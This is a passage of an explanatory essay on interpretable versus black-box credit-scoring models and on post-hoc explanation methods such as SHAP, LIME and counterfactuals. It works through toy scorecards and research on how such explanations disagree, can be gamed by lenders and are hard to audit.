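The credit example is a fairer test. In 2018 FICO released data on about 10,000 home-equity credit applications, with 23 features, and asked competition entrants to build a black box and then explain it. A team that included Rudin submitted a readable model instead and won a recognition award. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared that model with many others using AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

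| Model | AUC with the original features | AUC with redesigned features |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a linear model (legible) | 0.771 | 0.801 |
| XGBoost, boosted trees (black box) | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Best neural network (black box) | 0.764 | 0.800 |
| The team's own model (legible) | – | 0.806 |

The redesigned features replace a number, such as the average age of a person's credit accounts, with yes-or-no questions about whether it lies below certain values. With the original features, boosted trees slightly outperformed the linear model. With the new ones, every type of model improved and the gap closed. The differences in the last column are much smaller than the variation between test samples, which was around 0.03, so the models are best treated as tied. This is enough to support Rudin's argument, since a lender that gains no accuracy from a black box has little reason to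 accept its drawbacks.

In the 2025 paper, Rudin explains why such ties should be common. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on events that no application form contains, such as an illness or a divorce. Two applicants with identical features can therefore have different outcomes, and no model can predict both correctly. When outcomes are this noisy, a complex model tends to fit chance patterns in the training data and do worse on new cases, so developers have to restrict it. Many models then perform about equally well, and if the set is large enough, it probably includes a simple one. The argument makes accurate, legible models likely but not certain, because it depends on the outcomes being noisy enough and on simple models being able to approximate the complex ones.

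Breiman and Rudin also mean different things by "simple". Rudin suggests that Breiman had in mind linear models and the decision trees of the 1980s, which a computer built one question at a time without searching for the best tree overall. Rudin's own examples include generalised additive models, or GAMs, which *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) writes as follows:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃, x₄) + …

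A GAM resembles a scorecard in which each feature has a curve instead of a fixed number of points. For example, the risk of reoffending can fall with age and then level off, which a straight line can't represent. A term such as f₃ covers an interaction between two features, and a reader can view it as a coloured grid.

### Where complex models clearly win

Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate in image and text tasks, which have little noise of the kind described above. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so there is a right answer for a complex model to find. The raw features, such as single pixels, are also meaningless on their own, so the network has to build useful features from millions of pixels before it can classify anything.

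Some researchers have also tried to make image models legible. Rudin describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. They were about as accurate as the networks they were derived from. A reader can check which parts the model compared, but the similarity scores still come from an ordinary network, so that part of the model is still a black box.

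The dispute is hardest to settle for tables of data, the kind that lenders use. Much of the recent evidence comes from TabArena, a public benchmark that compares models on 51 datasets from practical problems. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) explains TabArena's main measure, an Elo rating like those used in chess. Each dataset counts as a set of matches between models, and 1,000 points is the level of a random forest with standard settings, an older method that combines many decision trees.

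The main legible contender is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a GAM whose curves the computer builds up from small trees. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) singles it out as one of two promising recent legible models. When the benchmark began, *TabArena* (2025) gave the EBM a rating of 1,292, against 1,532 for LightGBM and 1,489 for CatBoost, two popular versions of boosted trees. A later table in Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, covers 99 entries and includes a new type of competitor:

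| Model | Elo | Average cut in error if the best model for each dataset replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a tabular foundation model (black box) | 1,957 | 4% |
| LightGBM, boosted trees (black box) | 1,411 | 17% |
| CatBoost, boosted trees (black box) | 1,400 | 17% |
| EBM (legible) | 1,254 | 21% |
| Linear model (legible) | 988 | 34% |

On the usual Elo scale, LightGBM's lead of 156 points over the EBM means it would win on about 71% of datasets. But Elo counts narrow and wide wins equally, and the average difference in error (last column) is modest. Kumo-Tabular would beat the EBM on about 98% of datasets, and its errors are substantially lower. The gaps are wider when the task is to predict a quantity, such as a price, where the EBM rates 1,150 and CatBoost 1,521. The 2025 and 2026 ratings aren't directly comparable because the set of competing models has changed.

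The leading models are still improving. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) implies a rating of 1,998 for LimiX-2-1016, the top model on a newer version of the leaderboard with 109 entries.

Unlike the other models in the table, a tabular foundation model isn't trained on the lender's old loans. Its developer has already trained it on a huge number of other tables, and the lender supplies the old loans as part of the input, together with the new applicant's details. The model then predicts the outcome in one go. Cheng and colleagues trained their own model, TabAbax, entirely on artificial tables that a program generated. Someone who searched its parameters for a rule about job tenure therefore wouldn't find one, because the parameters hold a general method for spotting patterns in tables. Any rule for this applicant forms during the calculation and depends on every old loan in the input.

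These results count against the strongest version of Rudin's position. The 2025 paper says that very complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems because they can't. TabArena doesn't sort its datasets by noise, so its results don't directly refute that claim, but a lead this large across 51 practical datasets is hard to reconcile with the idea that complexity rarely helps on tabular data.

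The average still hides cases where black-box models are not meaningfully more accurate. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared models that screen people for heart disease from survey answers. The interpretable EBM scored 0.8430, XGBoost 0.8430, CatBoost 0.8439 and TabICL, a tabular foundation model, 0.8440. These differences are far below 0.005, which the researchers had set in advance as the smallest difference that would matter. The EBM took a tenth of a second to produce predictions for 88,413 people, while TabICL took more than 19 minutes on a graphics chip. Rudin's theory predicts this tie, because heart disease, like loan repayment, depends on much that a questionnaire can't capture.

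A lender therefore can't use a general ranking to find out how much accuracy it would lose by choosing a model that people can read. It has to train both kinds of model on its own loans and compare them.

### What legible models cost to build

Benchmarks such as TabArena give every model the same fixed features. Rudin objects to comparisons of this kind because, in practice, analysts who can read a model notice mistakes in the data, correct them and train again. Her example is a project to predict fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, using records going back to the 19th century. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Larger gains came when the power company's engineers read the models, spotted false assumptions and helped to fix the dataset.

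Making a legible model accurate takes labour that a benchmark doesn't measure. Rudin concedes that legible models can require considerable computing and expert knowledge, and that many organisations have no analysts with the right training. In the FICO project, Chen and colleagues used their own procedure to choose the cut-off values for each feature, and sorted the 23 features into ten groups by subject. They also forced the predicted risk to move in the expected direction, so that a longer credit history, for instance, could never count against an applicant. The redesigned features raised the linear model's AUC from 0.771 to 0.801, more than the difference between the linear model and boosted trees on either set of features.

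Choosing a legible model takes work too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 legible methods on 216 datasets. For predicting quantities, EBMs were consistently among the best. For yes-or-no outcomes such as repayment, no method was reliably better than the others, and the characteristics of a dataset didn't help to predict which would do best, so a lender would have to try several. Methods that search for the smallest possible model also took significantly longer to train.

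Simplicity can also harm small groups. Chang and colleagues found that GAMs which use only a few features can miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that a model with limited complexity often reaches acceptable accuracy most easily by fitting the majority. If self-employed borrowers make up 2% of the old loans, a rule that describes them well may reduce the overall error too little to offset its λ. Leaving that rule out would barely change average accuracy, so a lender that requires a readable model should measure errors for each group separately.

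Commercial incentives mostly favour black boxes. Tran argues that competition pushes companies to put performance and speed ahead of explainability. Rudin adds that a company can charge for each prediction from a secret model but would struggle to sell three rules that anyone could copy. Rudin proposes banning black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever a legible model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report the accuracy of legible alternatives, which would at least force companies to try them.

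Neither rule would remove the language model from the lender's system, because no scorecard can read an employer's letter. But the lender uses it only to find a date, which a loan officer can check against the letter in seconds, and Model 1 does the scoring. If the language model instead read the whole file and recommended a decision, the lender might gain some accuracy but would lose the four numbers that anyone can add up.

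## How explanations are computed after the decision

A lender can find the reason for a refusal by reading Model 1, but not by reading a black box. It can instead send the black box altered versions of the application and see how the score changes. Post-hoc methods turn these changes into an explanation. They are separate from the model, so the same method works on a scorecard, boosted trees or a neural network.

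Three types of method are common for computing explanations after a decision. One divides the score among the features, another fits a simple model to the scores of similar applications, and a third searches for a change to the application that would reverse the decision. Model 1 can be explained without these methods, but its simple formula makes it useful for showing what their results mean.

### Shapley values: each feature's share of the score

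An attribution gives each feature a share of the score. The best-known attribution method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953.

The inputs are the model, the applicant's features and a comparison group. The computer starts with the average score of the group, as if it knew nothing about the applicant. It then reveals the applicant's features one at a time and notes how much the average changes at each step. A feature's share is its average change over all possible orders. With M features, the share of feature i is:

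φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features there are six orders, and J comes first in two of them, so the empty set has a weight of 2/6 when i is J. v(S) is the average score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others have values from the comparison group, so the second bracket is the change in that average when i is added to S.

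Suppose all eight possible profiles are equally common, so the average score is 85. Half of the profiles earn 40 points for a steady job, but the refused applicant's does not, so revealing J = 0 lowers the average by 20. Revealing D = 1 raises it by 15, and revealing A = 1 raises it by 10. Adding these shares to the average gives the applicant's score: 85 − 20 + 15 + 10 = 90.

The order makes no difference here, because each feature in Model 1 is worth a fixed number of points. It matters once features interact, as they do in the variant where a steady job counts for more if debts are heavy:

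score = 40 + 50J + 30D + 20A − 30JD

The applicant still scores 90, and the average is now 82.5. Revealing J lowers the average by 17.5 if D is still hidden, but by only 10 if D has already been revealed. SHAP reports the mean of the two changes, −13.75.

Lundberg and Lee show that only one way of dividing a score among features has three properties: the shares add up to the score, a missing feature gets no share, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. This is a good argument for Shapley's rule over the alternatives. But they take the value function v as given, so their result doesn't determine which comparison group to use.

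### The choice of comparison group

If the lender compares the refused applicant with someone who meets all three criteria and scores 130, the shares change completely. The table shows two more comparisons.

| Compared with | Starting score | J | D | A | Applicant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight profiles, equally common | 85 | −20 | +15 | +10 | 90 |
| Someone who meets all three criteria | 130 | −40 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
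| Someone who just passes (J = 1, D = 0, A = 1) | 100 | −40 | +30 | 0 | 90 |
| Someone who meets none of the criteria | 40 | 0 | +30 | +20 | 90 |

Every row is correct. The first explains why the applicant scored five points above average, even though the lender refused the application. The second explains why the applicant fell 40 points short of a perfect score. In the last row the job has no share, because neither person has been in their job for two years, so the reason in the lender's letter does not appear.

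The shares also depend on who else applies, even if the applicant's file and Model 1 stay the same. If 90% of applicants had a steady job, J's share in the first row would be −36, and if only 10% did, it would be −4.

In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) found the same effect in simulated credit records. One refused applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53% of their available revolving credit, such as credit cards. The missed payments contributed most to the gap in scores between this applicant and a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. Credit use contributed most when the comparison was with passing applicants who had more similar payment histories and used 27% of their credit on average. The official interpretations of Regulation B, the US credit rule, describe comparisons both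 with applicants at or just above the passing score and with all applicants.

*The Explanation Game* (2019) argues that the person who receives the explanation should choose the comparison deliberately, because each comparison answers a different question. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for explaining credit refusals that at least makes the choice visible. It uses Baseline Shapley, which compares the applicant with a single reference profile, as in the last three rows of the table.

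A less visible choice is how to fill in the features that the computer has not yet revealed. In the earlier extreme case, J and A always agree. If the lender then uses the job-only scorecard, 40 + 60J + 30D, the attributions for a borrower with both the steady job and the old account depend on the version of SHAP. One version fills in each feature independently and gives the job +30 and the account 0. Another fills in values that normally accompany those already revealed. Because the old account implies the steady job, each gets +15, although the scorecard doesn't use the account. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the second way but allowed the first as an approximation. The two agree in general only if the features are independent, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods.

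### Local surrogates: a simple model of the neighbourhood

Instead of dividing up one score, a local surrogate imitates the black box for applications similar to the one in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the standard method, LIME, in *Why Should I Trust You?*. The computer alters the application at random many times, gets the black box's score for each altered version, and gives more weight to versions close to the original. It then fits a simple model g, usually a linear one with few features, to these scores:

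minimise over g: Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered application, f(z) is the black box's score for it and g(z) is the simple model's score. The weight π(z) shrinks as z gets further from the original application, and Ω(g) is a penalty for the simple model's complexity. This resembles Rudin's penalty for model size, but LIME uses its simple model only to describe the black box, not to replace it.

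For the refused applicant, changing J to 1 gives 130, changing D to 0 gives 60, and changing A to 0 gives 70. Because Model 1 is linear, a linear surrogate fitted to J, D and A recovers the formula's points of 40, 30 and 20. LIME's +40 for the job is consistent with SHAP's −20, because the first is what a steady job would add to the score and the second is how much the lack of one lowered this applicant's score compared with the average.

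With the interacting variant, the result depends on how quickly the weights shrink. If only the closest applications count, the surrogate gives J 20 points, D 30 and A 20. If all eight profiles count equally, it gives J 35, D 15 and A 20. For the same applicant and model, debts are the most important feature under the first setting and the least important under the second.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear surrogate if the black box is strongly non-linear even close to the case, and they suggest reporting how well the surrogate fits. They also used LIME to find a flaw that the accuracy figure did not reveal. One of their classifiers sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. In the training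 data, 99% of the posts containing this word were about atheism.

Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's procedure produces Shapley values with one particular choice of weights. Their method, Kernel SHAP, can estimate these values from a sample of feature sets. This is useful because the exact formula needs v for every possible set, and 20 features form more than a million sets.

### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that reverses the decision

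A counterfactual leaves out shares and weights. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who earned £30,000 and learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The inputs are the model, the application x, a target score y′ and a measure of distance d. The computer then searches for an altered application x′:

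minimise over x′: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises differing from the real application. The computer raises λ until the score is close enough to the target.

The search is short in Model 1 because D and A are already 1, and changing either would lower the score. Changing J to 1 gives a score of 130, which is enough for approval. The lender can write, "If you had been in your current job for two years, we would have approved your loan."

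An applicant who meets none of the criteria scores 40. A steady job and low debts would raise the score to 110, and a steady job and an old account would raise it to 100. Either change would secure the loan, and they tie because each involves two features. They're very different as advice, however, since someone might pay off debts within two years but can't make a new bank account five years old in that time. Larger models allow many more ties. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 1,140 ways to change three of them.

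When features have many possible values, the method also needs a way to compare changes in them, such as €1,000 of income and a year in a job. Wachter and colleagues show that the choice of comparison changes the explanation, using a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, they searched for changes that would raise the prediction to the average. With unscaled distances, the search raised the grade average to an impossible 8.4 and the exam score to 20.6. When they divided each change by the feature's typical spread, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

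The same experiment shows that a counterfactual can omit a factor the model relies on. For the two black students among the five examples, the search changed the exam score and also changed the student's race to white, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race. For the three white students it left race unchanged, so those results alone could easily have given the impression that race was irrelevant to the same network.

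Whoever sets the distance measure influences which counterfactual counts as closest, and whoever runs the search can choose among the results. The lender or its software supplier normally does both. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) warns that when the interests of the explanation's provider and recipient differ, the provider has an incentive to pick the explanation that suits it best. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proves that such explanations can carry no information about a sufficiently complex model. It adds that practical programs use shortcuts and may miss the closest counterfactual.

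Several proposals would weaken the provider's control. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people a varied set of counterfactuals. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports that even very similar methods produce significantly different counterfactuals, and recommends running several methods and discarding the results that others outperform. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, would let the affected person test a limited number of changes on the model. Their proposal shifts the most control to the applicant, who no longer depends on the lender's idea of a small change.

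### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this difficulty in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees mostly used "disagreement" to mean different top features, a different order of features or opposite signs. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods could not be compared, which is sensible given the +40 and −20 for Model 1.

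The researchers then compared six attribution methods on four datasets. One measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods put the features in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for several defendants. Agreement was worse for a network that sorted news articles using words as features. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP largely agreed about which patches mattered, with a correlation of 0.90, but two methods that work on single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

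The team also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they dealt with such conflicts. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found a milder version of the problem in a credit-risk model. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features but ranked them differently. LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owned a home, came eleventh under SHAP. The rank correlation for the eight shared features was only 0.43 on one common measure and 0.52 on another, though these are rough estimates because there are so few features. A lender that reported only the main reason could give a different one depending on which method it used.

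### When one method disagrees with itself

Explanations of the same decision can differ even when they come from a single method. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP five times on the same model and the same applicants. Each run used a new random sample of 100 past cases as the comparison group, a size common in SHAP's tutorials. The researchers counted how often the leading features differed between two runs.

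With a neural network trained on 45,000 borrowers, the leading feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between runs. With the same type of network and data on 988 German loan applicants, it differed in only 4.4%. Even with the German data, individuals could get contradictory explanations. The model was 94% confident that one applicant was a bad risk. One run listed the size of the loan, the number of existing loans and the loan's duration as the three main factors, and another listed savings, the current account and credit history.

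The shares changed little between runs, but when several features have nearly equal shares, a small change can reorder them. This can happen even with Model 1. In a random sample of 100 people from the eight equally common profiles, about 50 will have a steady job and about 50 will have low debts. If the sample contains 42 of each, J's share is −16.8 and D's is +17.4, so low debts become the largest factor in the score of an applicant the lender refused. D overtakes J in about 2% of random samples of 100.

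Larger samples make the explanations more consistent but take longer to compute. On the larger dataset, the three leading features differed in 49% of comparisons with a sample of 100 past cases and in 19% with 1,600. One run with 100 cases took about 24 hours on a graphics chip for 9,000 applicants, or roughly ten seconds per applicant, and the time presumably grows in proportion to the sample size.

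A fix that takes less computation is to replace the random sample with 100 typical profiles built from the data. Repeated runs then give much more consistent explanations, but these can differ from the ones SHAP gives with the full training data. For a decision tree trained on the larger dataset, the three leading features differed in 89% of comparisons with typical profiles, against 6% with random samples. A lender that checked only whether its explanations were repeatable would have chosen the typical profiles.

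Explanations also depend on how a lender groups a feature's values. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, sorted people's ages into bands, much as Model 1 reduces time in a job to "two years or more", and kept the classifier fixed. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, but between 45% and 94% kept the same predicted class and had a large change in their SHAP attribution. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when Patel repeated the same calculation. The order of the features barely changed, however, so if a lender reported only the leading reasons, those reasons would have been less affected than in the experiments by Hwang and colleagues.

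### Different answers to different questions

Many of these differences come from the methods' assumptions rather than from errors. Sarpong and Commey argue that it therefore usually makes no sense to ask which of two attributions is correct. They list five choices on which methods can differ, including what counts as an absent feature, what the case is compared with and which neighbouring cases count as local. *GRANITE* (2026) similarly defines disagreement as a difference that comes from how methods fill in missing features or treat interactions.

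Model 1 supports this defence. Its attributions, surrogate and counterfactual all follow correctly from one formula, and anyone who knows which question each answers can reconcile them. The defence doesn't cover the variation between repeated runs of SHAP, because the question, model and applicant stayed the same and only the random sample changed. That variation is estimation error, which a lender can reduce with more computation.

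Applicants cannot properly interpret an explanation if they are not told what comparison it is based on. If the lender can choose the comparison group after seeing the results, it can select a flattering reason and still report a correct calculation. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution. A lender could go further by fixing the method, comparison group and settings in advance and storing them with the random seed in the decision record, so that an auditor can reproduce both the decision and its explanation.

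*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that established tests of how faithful an explanation is to the model can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test keeps only the parts of the input that the explanation names and checks whether they still support the output. Another removes those parts and checks whether the support falls. Suppose a language model finds an applicant's debt in two documents, and the explanation names only one of them. The explanation does well on the first test because that document is enough to support the output, and badly on the second because the model can still read the debt in the other document.

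## Why an accurate explanation can say little about a complex model

SHAP gave the refused applicant −20 points for the short time in the job, +15 for low debts and +10 for the old account. These shares are correct for both Model 1 and Model 2, another invented model with the same features and approval mark. Two years in the job would have secured the loan under Model 1 but made no difference under Model 2.

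### Two models, one explanation

Model 2 has no formula as short as Model 1's, so the table lists its score for every possible applicant:

| J | D | A | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 20 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 (the refused applicant) | 90 | 90 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 140 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 110 | 150 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 130 | 90 |

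Both columns average 85, so if all eight profiles are equally common, SHAP starts from 85 under either model. J's share depends on how far the average moves when the computer reveals J = 0. Under Model 2 the possible changes are:

| Already revealed | Average before | Average after revealing J = 0 | Change | Proportion of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | 55 | −30 | 2/6 |
| D | 90 | 60 | −30 | 1/6 |
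| A | 85 | 55 | −30 | 1/6 |
| D and A | 90 | 90 | 0 | 2/6 |

In the first row, for example, the four profiles with J = 0 score 80, 20, 30 and 90, which average 55. J's share is the mean change over all six orders: (−30 − 30 − 30 − 30 + 0 + 0) / 6 = −20. The same steps give +15 for D and +10 for A.

The applicant cares most about the last row. For someone with low debts and an old account, Model 2 gives 90 points with or without a steady job. But that comparison has only a third of the weight in the steady job's share, and the rest goes to comparisons for people with other debts or other accounts. Under Model 2, a steady job adds 120 points for someone with low debts or an old account but not both, and nothing for anyone else.

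A lender that used Model 2 and based its letter on the shares would give the same reason as before, that the time in the job was too short. That reason is accurate, because neither model approves anyone with less than two years in the job. But the applicant could wait, reapply and get the same 90 points. To be approved, they would need both a steady job and either heavier debts or a newer bank account.

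No sensible lender would design Model 2 by hand, but its decisions would not look strange in the lender's files, because the two models make the same decision for seven of the eight profiles and differ only for people who meet all three criteria. Other models also fit the same explanation. For example, if every difference between the two columns were 1.5 times as large, the shares would stay the same and a steady job would lower the applicant's score to 70.

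An applicant who knew that the lender used a scorecard could rule all this out. Half of the profiles have a steady job, so in a scorecard a share of −20 means that the job is worth 40 points. The same calculation gives 30 and 20 points for the other two features, and the score then gives the starting 40 points. The three shares and the score are enough to determine a scorecard's four parameters, but not the eight scores of an unrestricted model. With 20 yes-or-no features, the explanation and the score supply 21 numbers, which matches a scorecard's 21 parameters, but an unrestricted model can have 1,048,576 different scores.

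### What makes an explanation informative

The value of an explanation therefore depends on what its reader already knows about the model. Günther and colleagues build a general definition on this idea. Let F be all the models that the reader considers possible. The score narrows F, and the explanation may narrow it further:

F_predict = the models in F that give the applicant the same score

F_explain = the models in F_predict for which the same explanation would be correct

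The explanation is informative if, for some other applicants picked at random, it has some chance of ruling out a set of predictions that the score alone left possible. It is uninformative if it rules out no such set, however many applicants are picked.

A faithful explanation can fail this test. "We refused your application because you scored 90 points" reflects exactly what produced the decision, but gives the applicant no information beyond the score.

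An explanation can also rule out some models and still be uninformative. One common type gives the slope of the score, which is how fast it changes as each feature changes slightly. In a decision tree, a tiny change in income almost never leads to a different end point, so the slope is zero for almost everyone. A slope of zero rules out trees with a cutoff at exactly the applicant's income. But moving that cutoff very slightly gives a tree that fits the explanation and makes the same predictions for everyone else in the sample.

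Model 2's shares meet this low standard because, together with the score, they fix the average of the eight profiles at 85. But they don't answer the applicant's main question. Günther and colleagues therefore call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

### Which explanations fail, and for which models

Günther and colleagues apply the definition to slopes, SHAP, counterfactuals and anchors. An anchor is a rule that covers the applicant and most similar cases, such as "the lender refuses 95% of people with less than two years in the job and an income below €35,000".

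| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the reader knows that the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | any smooth function, even one of limited steepness | a smooth function of limited steepness and limited curvature |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth, or a GAM built from such trees | a decision tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |
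| Anchor without exceptions | – | a decision tree, even one of unlimited depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a decision tree of limited depth, or a function of limited steepness if the lender also gives the counterfactual's score |
| Closest counterfactual | – | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

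The proof is easiest to follow for slopes. We start with any smooth model that gives our applicant 90 points, and any 1,000 other applicants. None of the 1,000 has exactly the same details as our applicant, so a small region around our applicant contains none of them. Inside that region, we can bend the model until its slope matches the explanation, and join the bent part smoothly to the rest. The new model fits the explanation, and its predictions for the 1,000 people have not changed. The explanation is therefore consistent with any set of predictions for them, and the same construction works for a million people.

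A limit on curvature blocks the construction, because the slope can no longer change abruptly. Suppose that a larger model also uses income, and that an applicant with 90 points learns that the slope is 2 points per €1,000. With no limit on curvature, this might hold only for the next cent. If the slope can change by at most 0.1 for each €1,000 of income, a raise of h thousand euros changes the score by an amount within these bounds:

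2h − 0.05h² ≤ change in score ≤ 2h + 0.05h²

A raise of €10,000 would then add between 15 and 25 points, which is enough for approval.

SHAP uses information from further away because it compares the applicant with other people, but it too can reveal little about a tree with no size limit. An applicant's shares depend only on the model's overall average and its scores for profiles that match the applicant on at least one value. With three yes-or-no features, nearly every profile matches. But if income, debts and savings are exact amounts, almost no two people share a value, and a deep enough tree can give each of 1,000 people a separate end point without changing the applicant's shares.

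The result for GAMs is more surprising, since people can read these models and SHAP recovers exactly what each curve contributes to an applicant's score. But that contribution is only one point on each curve. If the curves can jump anywhere, an income of €30,000 may lower the score by 8 points while €30,001 raises it by 12. Someone who has only the applicant's SHAP values can't see this jump, though it is visible on the whole curve.

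A counterfactual likewise identifies one profile that the lender would approve, but an unrestricted model might refuse every similar profile. The closest counterfactual is more informative because it implies that the lender would refuse every profile nearer to the applicant's, but search programs can miss it.

Collecting explanations from many applicants does not help. Günther and colleagues prove that their negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, because a sufficiently flexible model can satisfy each explanation by changing in a tiny region. For anchors, the proof requires that the rules don't overlap.

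*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) reports a related result for every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if its shares add up to the whole difference between the score and its starting point, and linear if adding two models together also adds their shares. For moderately rich types of model, including neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves.

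Models 1 and 2 illustrate why. Suppose someone has to judge from the shares alone whether two years in the job would raise the applicant's score. The shares are identical, so any fixed rule gives the same answer for both models and is wrong about one of them, which is no better on average than tossing a coin.

A direct test is more informative. Changing J to 1 and running Model 2 again gives 90, so one query answers the question. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this general approach of deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. A lender can do this easily, but an applicant who has only a letter can't.

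### What it costs to check an explanation

Even an informative explanation is of little use if nobody can tell whether it is correct. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers what an auditor, or a group of applicants who pool their letters, can check using only a random sample of decisions and their explanations. It treats an explanation as a region around the applicant and a simple rule that should match the model there. Anchors have this form and LIME roughly does, but SHAP doesn't, because its shares don't define a region.

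An auditor checks an explanation by comparing its rule with the decisions that other people in the same region received. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of decisions needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to locality, the share of the population in the smallest region. If each region contains one person in 1,000, a file of 20,000 decisions includes about 20 people per region. If each contains one in a million, the file usually includes nobody else from an applicant's region, and someone could invent the explanations without the auditor noticing.

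Regions can shrink very quickly as the number of features, d, increases. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, a linear rule either mislabels at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. That limit is one case in 19,683 with 10 features and about one in 1.2 billion with 20. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed this example to show how small regions can get, so a lender's data may be less difficult. They expect anchors to remain checkable for tables with few features, because the anchor method looks for large regions.

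An auditor who can choose the queries has an easier task. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, suggest testing an anchor by drawing random cases that fit its rule. If n is the number of cases, the chance that the measured precision is wrong by Δ or more is at most 2e^(−2Δ²n). A margin of five percentage points at 95% confidence therefore takes 738 cases, to check one explanation for one applicant. For a counterfactual, one query shows whether the lender would approve the altered application, but proving that no closer counterfactual exists can be computationally hard. Yadav et al. conclude that an auditor who distrusts the provider may do better to ignore anchors and test the model directly.

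Cryptography can let a customer check the calculation without seeing the model. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), a bank publishes a commitment, a short code that binds it to one set of parameters without revealing them. With each decision, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof that lets the customer verify that the bank ran LIME correctly on those parameters. In tests with small neural networks, producing a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds.

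This removes the need for a large sample of decisions, but it proves only that the calculation is correct. For Model 2, a linear surrogate gives a steady job 60 points if all eight profiles count equally and none if only the closest ones count. A lender could supply a valid proof for whichever setting it had committed to.

### How far the results apply in practice

The negative theorems use a strict standard, under which every model counts as possible, however contrived, and an explanation is informative only if it rules something out with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations together could make some models very unlikely without ruling them out. Their results also cover only tabular data, so they don't apply to the language model that reads the employer's letter.

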